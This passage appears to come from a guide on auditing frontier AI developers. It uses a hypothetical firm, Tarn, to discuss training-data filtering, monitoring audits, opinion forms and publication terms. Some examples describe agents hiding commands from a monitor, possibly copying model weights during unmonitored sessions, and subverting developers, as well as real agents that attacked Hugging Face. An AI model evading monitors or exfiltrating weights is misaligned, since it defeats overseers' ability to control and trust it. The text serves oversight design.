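Here each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the error on that text. H describes how these gradients change as the weights change. It is far too big to calculate exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it. A negative influence means that the document helped the model answer.

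Tarn's auditor could use this to find documents that the filter missed and have a biologist read them. Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions to choose what to filter. But the method estimates the effect of a small change around the finished model, not what would have happened if Tarn had removed 10,000 papers before training. If 100 documents teach the same fact, each may get a low score because the other 99 remain. The auditor therefore has good reason to read a document with a high score, but can't treat low scores as evidence that the model would have lacked the knowledge without those documents.

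The strongest substitute for a full ablation is an experiment that Tarn runs while the auditor watches, under a plan they fix beforehand:

1. Tarn and the auditor write down the sizes, seeds, amount of training, tests and smallest drop that would count as success.
2. Tarn gives the auditor fingerprints of both datasets, and the auditor checks that they differ only as planned.
3. The auditor keeps its test questions secret until training ends.
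4. Tarn logs every run, including those that crash, and the auditor compares the log with the computing records.
5. The auditor tests both sets of models, tries to restore the knowledge and reports the result whatever it is.

The unfiltered models may contain exactly the knowledge Tarn is trying to keep out, so Tarn has to guard them and delete them when the auditor has finished.

### Who should oversee training data

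A government institute, a data regulator (such as one that enforces privacy law in Europe) or the developer's internal audit department could do some of this work instead of an auditor.

| | Access | Skill | Computing power | Authority | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | What the contract or law allows | Strong on models and evidence, but may need to hire biologists | Little of its own | Can publish a conclusion but not give orders | Mostly under its contract; Illinois sets no penalty for careless work |
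| Government institute | Usually voluntary | Strong, with access to secret expertise | Enough for medium-sized experiments | Usually none over developers | Answers to government, and hard to sue |
| Data regulator | Can demand records within its legal remit | Strong on law and personal data, weak on weapons and model training | Little | Can issue fines and order changes | Courts can overturn its decisions |
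| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Knows the company's systems | The developer's, if managers agree | Can go to the board, but managers may resist | Staff answer to the company, which answers for its public claims |

Internal auditors have the best access. They can follow every change to the filter as it happens, which an auditor who visits for four months can't do. But they are also the least independent, and Brundage and colleagues are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". Tarn's internal auditors should therefore collect the evidence and test it first, and the outside auditor should recheck a sample.

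Government institutes have the skill to check ablation experiments. Staff of the British AI Security Institute worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein experiments, so they know from experience how to train and attack filtered models. The American institute, CAISI, found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and turned them into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But neither institute can force OpenAI to open its training data to inspection.

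A privacy regulator can demand records, but its job is to protect personal data, and a paper on making a virus spread more easily may contain none. The EU's AI Office has a more suitable remit because it has powers to investigate systemic risk. It could use auditors' skills without leaving them to negotiate access on their own.

Auditors can oversee training data in the sense of checking what a developer did with it, and they can start some of that work now. They can inspect the filter's records, recalculate scores from the individual answers, check that both models in an ablation had equal training, and look for missing runs. These checks require Tarn's files and a good statistician but almost no computing power. An auditor with an accredited specialty in biosecurity could also judge whether the test questions were suitable.

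Running new experiments takes more access and money. Six small models would cost about $600,000, which is the top of the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit. It makes sense for Tarn to provide the computing power, as long as the auditor controls the plan and the test questions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo includes tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. That is a start, but the agreement doesn't cover hazardous biology.

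Public authorities should decide which data are too dangerous for anyone to train on. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little and did not try to settle where the limit should be. A strict limit could make a model less useful to vaccine researchers, while a loose one could help someone make a weapon. Both harms would fall on people who never hired the auditor. An auditor that set the limit would later have to audit its own decision, and it could not make a rival developer follow the same rule.

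Governments also have classified knowledge they can't share with an auditor. When Anthropic built a classifier to spot dangerous nuclear questions from users, it wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some not, and sent the classifier's results to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency could check whether the prompts were sorted correctly without revealing classified information. An agency could check a training-data filter in the same way, using invented documents instead of prompts.

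Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. A government might also use a list of forbidden data to suppress knowledge that merely embarrasses it. The law should therefore limit the list to defined hazards, publish the criteria even where the details stay secret, and let developers and researchers appeal. Until such a list exists, Tarn will keep choosing what its filter removes. The auditor can report whether Tarn removed what it chose to remove, and should say that nobody outside the company approved the choice.

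## Reporting the findings and acting on them

Tarn's auditor has finished its tests and must now write its report. Most readers will see only a redacted copy, and many will read only the opinion. Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The structure below also includes disagreement and what the auditor could not find out.

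| Part | What Tarn's report might contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | "From March to June 2028, our monitoring covered all staff use of the two models above our hacking threshold." |
| Scope | All 14 of Tarn's computing clusters, but not its customers' machines, with the reason |
| Access | What the auditor asked for, what it got, and what Tarn delayed or refused |
| Method | A comparison of two lists of routes, a search of the logs for 300 random sessions, and 12 interviews |
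| Conclusion | The opinion and the assurance level behind it |
| Dissent | One team member's view that 300 sessions were too few, and any objection from Tarn |
| Not assessed | Whether Tarn kept a machine out of every record |
| Lapse conditions | Changes after which nobody should rely on the conclusion |
| Recommendations | What Tarn should fix, by when, and how the auditor will check |

AI auditors have good reasons to publish disagreements within the team, although financial auditors rarely do. Competent people can disagree about whether a model recognised that it was being tested, and a single signed opinion doesn't show how close the decision was. The lead auditor should still sign one opinion, so that the team can't use dissent to avoid reaching a conclusion.

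Tarn should see a draft of the report, because the auditor may have made mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Tarn may point out that a cluster has 300 chips, not 3,000, but it may not ask the auditor to change "weak" to "developing". The auditor should keep both versions and a list of the changes.

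### Four forms of opinion

A financial auditor who finds no material problem gives an unqualified opinion. A material problem, or a material gap in the evidence, leads to a qualified opinion if it affects only part of the accounts. If errors run through the accounts as a whole, the opinion is adverse. If the gaps in the evidence are that extensive, the auditor disclaims an opinion. For Tarn's claim, the four might read as follows:

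| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | "In our opinion, Tarn's monitoring covered, in all material respects, staff use of the two models from March 1 to June 30, 2028. We worked at AAL-2 and assumed that Tarn kept no computers out of its records." |
| Qualified | "Except for nine days in April, when engineers used the newer model without monitoring, Tarn's monitoring covered staff use of the two models from March 1 to June 30, 2028. We could not determine what the agents did in about 2,000 sessions on those days." |
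| Adverse | "In our opinion, Tarn's claim is false, because the monitor received no data from three of the 14 clusters on which staff used the two models. Those clusters ran 31% of the sessions we counted." |
| Disclaimer | "We give no opinion on Tarn's claim, because Tarn refused us its computing records and we had no other way to count sessions. Readers should not take the lack of an adverse opinion as support for the claim." |

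All four assume an audit at AAL-2 or above.

Materiality is harder to judge in AI than in accounting. An accountant can usually ignore an error of $1,000 at a company with $620 million in revenue. But a single unmonitored session out of 400,000 could be the one in which an agent copied the model's weights. The auditor should therefore judge a gap in monitoring by what an agent could have done during it, and write down the test before seeing the results. If the engineers' agents could reach the weights during those nine days in April, an adverse opinion might be fairer than a qualified one.

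A developer with something to hide might also refuse access to get a disclaimer instead of an adverse opinion. SB 315 requires the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" but doesn't explain what happens if the auditor can't tell. Anyone who relies on audits should treat a disclaimer that results from a refusal as a bad sign.

### When a conclusion lapses

Tarn's auditor examined the period up to June 30 and delivered its report on September 15. If Tarn publishes the report on October 15, the newest evidence in it will be 15 weeks old. The opinion about March to June may still be correct, but readers will want to know whether the monitoring works today.

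Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds. Tarn's report could provide that readers should stop relying on the opinion if:

- Tarn puts another model above the hacking threshold or changes the weights of either of the two;
- staff get a new route to the models, such as another cluster;
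- Tarn changes the monitor in a way that reduces what it sees;
- a serious incident or an employee's report contradicts one of the assumptions;
- six months pass.

The third condition needs careful wording. If Tarn updated its monitor every two weeks and any update ended the opinion, the opinion would lapse three months before publication. Tarn could instead test each new version on a fixed set of planted misconduct cases and send the auditor the results. The opinion would then lapse only if the monitor started to miss cases. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest automated monitoring for parts that change quickly, a new review after a major release or incident, and periodic deep assessments for matters that change slowly, such as governance.

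The auditor should keep a public page that marks each opinion as current, lapsed or withdrawn. An opinion is lapsed if nobody has checked it since the change, and withdrawn if the auditor now thinks it was wrong.

### Who controls publication

Developers used to have most of the control over how findings were reported. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reported outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A year later METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and published its own account. However, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it.

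That summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring had even tighter terms in one respect. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

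The November pilots handle reporting better. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect such behavior. Its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let it list the questions it could not assess. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to two restrictions it calls important. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for settling disputes and for "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security for the time a company gets to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

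| Term | Whose pilot | What it helps to prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Apollo | Openly deleting bad news | OpenAI may redact the evidence, so readers can't check the conclusion |
| The assessor may explain how redactions or other limits affected its conclusions | Apollo, Transluce | Gaps that readers don't know about | Readers learn that something is missing but not what |
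| The assessor may publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or other evidence establishes it; the assessor may report a refusal to attest | Apollo | Publishing rumors, and quiet refusals | The request may reveal which employee spoke |
| The assessor may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce | Leaks about unreleased products | The public may never hear of a serious finding |
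| Disputes can go to executives and then to a board committee, which also gets the unredacted report | Transluce | Managers hiding a finding from the board | No outsider makes the decision |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for a gap in the logs, and if it finds one, it doesn't need OpenAI's attestation. If the logs don't settle it, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to what happened, and report it if OpenAI refuses. It makes sense to check the logs first, because few people may have known about that weekend, and asking OpenAI could reveal who told Apollo.

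OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could use, but the period needs a fixed end. Security researchers often allow 90 days. If Tarn's auditor reported a flaw on September 15, the 90 days would end on December 14, two months after SB 315 requires Tarn to publish. Tarn could state in the October version that the auditor found a serious flaw, but redact the technical details until December.

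Dario Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence, according to an opinion piece in Financial Express. Either approach could fail in practice if the company alone decides what counts as confidential. The writer, a business adviser and investor, suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold from the public version. The published report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and whether the evaluator and the company disagreed. The pilots' published terms do not include such a reviewer.

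Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) The differing terms make the reports harder to interpret, because silence about an internal model in Transluce's report could mean that the model did well or that the agreement forbade publication. But OpenAI doesn't have the final say over the conclusions, which is a real improvement on the approval it required in June.

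The right to describe limits is probably the best protection against buried findings, because an assessor can use it without having to persuade OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will also report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. The ban on redacting unfavorable findings is weaker, since a company can nearly always find something confidential in the supporting evidence. The bar on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying term, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI's own operations. The board committee will at least receive the unredacted report, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act on it.

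Tarn's contract could combine the better terms and add the independent reviewer. It should also require the report to include the total number of redactions and the number that affect a reader's ability to judge the conclusion.

### What should follow a finding

Suppose the auditor finds that Tarn's agents can hide commands from the monitor in about one attempt in 20, and Tarn's engineers later report that they have repaired the flaw. The auditor should then repeat the attack, because the engineers may have blocked only the version they saw. If 59 new attempts all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 would now succeed, which is only enough to show that the success rate has fallen.

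Tarn's board committee and managers should receive the full report at the same time, and the committee should meet the auditor without the managers. For each recommendation, the committee can list who is responsible, the deadline and any reason for rejecting it. The next auditor should start with that list.

The regulator will often need to know too. In Illinois, it gets only the redacted report, but if the audit uncovers a critical safety incident, Tarn must report it within 72 hours. The contract should let the auditor tell the authorities if Tarn doesn't.

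A serious finding may also justify **delaying a release**. SB 315 doesn't make a release depend on the audit result, so Tarn would have to make that commitment itself, for example by promising not to release a model while an adverse opinion on its monitoring is in effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. But if an adverse opinion could delay a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars, Tarn's managers would have a strong motive to press the auditor for a qualified opinion instead. The more serious the consequences of an adverse opinion, the more important it is that someone other than the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

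An **insurer** could charge more, exclude losses caused by unmonitored agents, or insure Tarn only after a second test. It may currently be unclear whether an ordinary policy covers AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to respond quickly when insurers ask to exclude such risks, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for them. They also want public buyers to require audits, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defense.

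An audit may also matter in **court**. Under the text of SB 813 in GovBuddy, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failure to follow such a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. Because the clause concerns whether an audit took place, not what it found, Tarn could cite even an audit with poor results as a sign that it took care. The other side would then presumably want the court to see the findings. If Tarn had known about the flaw since September and an agent used it to damage a customer's network in December, the report could be the strongest evidence against the company.

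This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague reports. A law could reduce the problem by giving a company some credit for fixing a flaw promptly, but not just for being audited.

### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little an audit requirement can achieve when companies decide whether it applies to them. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell job applicants about the tool.

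The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because the duty applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Each employer judges whether its own tool does, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This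 may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with bad results stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't cover them.

The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right office.

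SB 315 should avoid the worst of this, because computing power and revenue are harder to argue about than whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision. But the developer still writes the framework that the auditor checks.

### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated the first 19 in April 2023, and most of their first audit reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms conducted most of these audits. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, but may not use the same one for more than ten years in a row.

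The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Minor successes therefore can't offset a serious failure, but readers have to check the details to see whether a negative opinion reflects one breach or many. If the opinion is anything but positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential material from the public version but must send the Commission the complete version and its reasons for the removals. Illinois would do well to copy this rule on confidential material.

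The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. It had opened that investigation two years earlier, before the first audit reports existed, so the audits did not prompt it. Audits may still be useful for checking routine duties, such as handling complaints properly. They are less convincing on broad duties, such as reducing "systemic risks" to elections or children, because the law doesn't specify how much reduction is enough, and the auditor may end up judging a platform by the platform's own benchmarks.

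### Signs of an empty audit

An honest audit may have one of the features below for a good reason. A reader who finds several should ask for the full report or assume the audit established very little.

- The company decided for itself whether it needed an audit, and nobody checked.
- The claim is so vague that no finding could have proved it false.
- The auditor confirmed that a procedure exists but never tested whether it works.
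- The report lists what the auditor saw but not what it asked for and didn't get.
- It gives no dates, model versions or lapse conditions.
- The company published a summary or a certificate, and no regulator or board member has read the rest.
- The auditor has never published an unfavorable opinion on any client.
- The same recommendation appears two years in a row, and nobody explains why.
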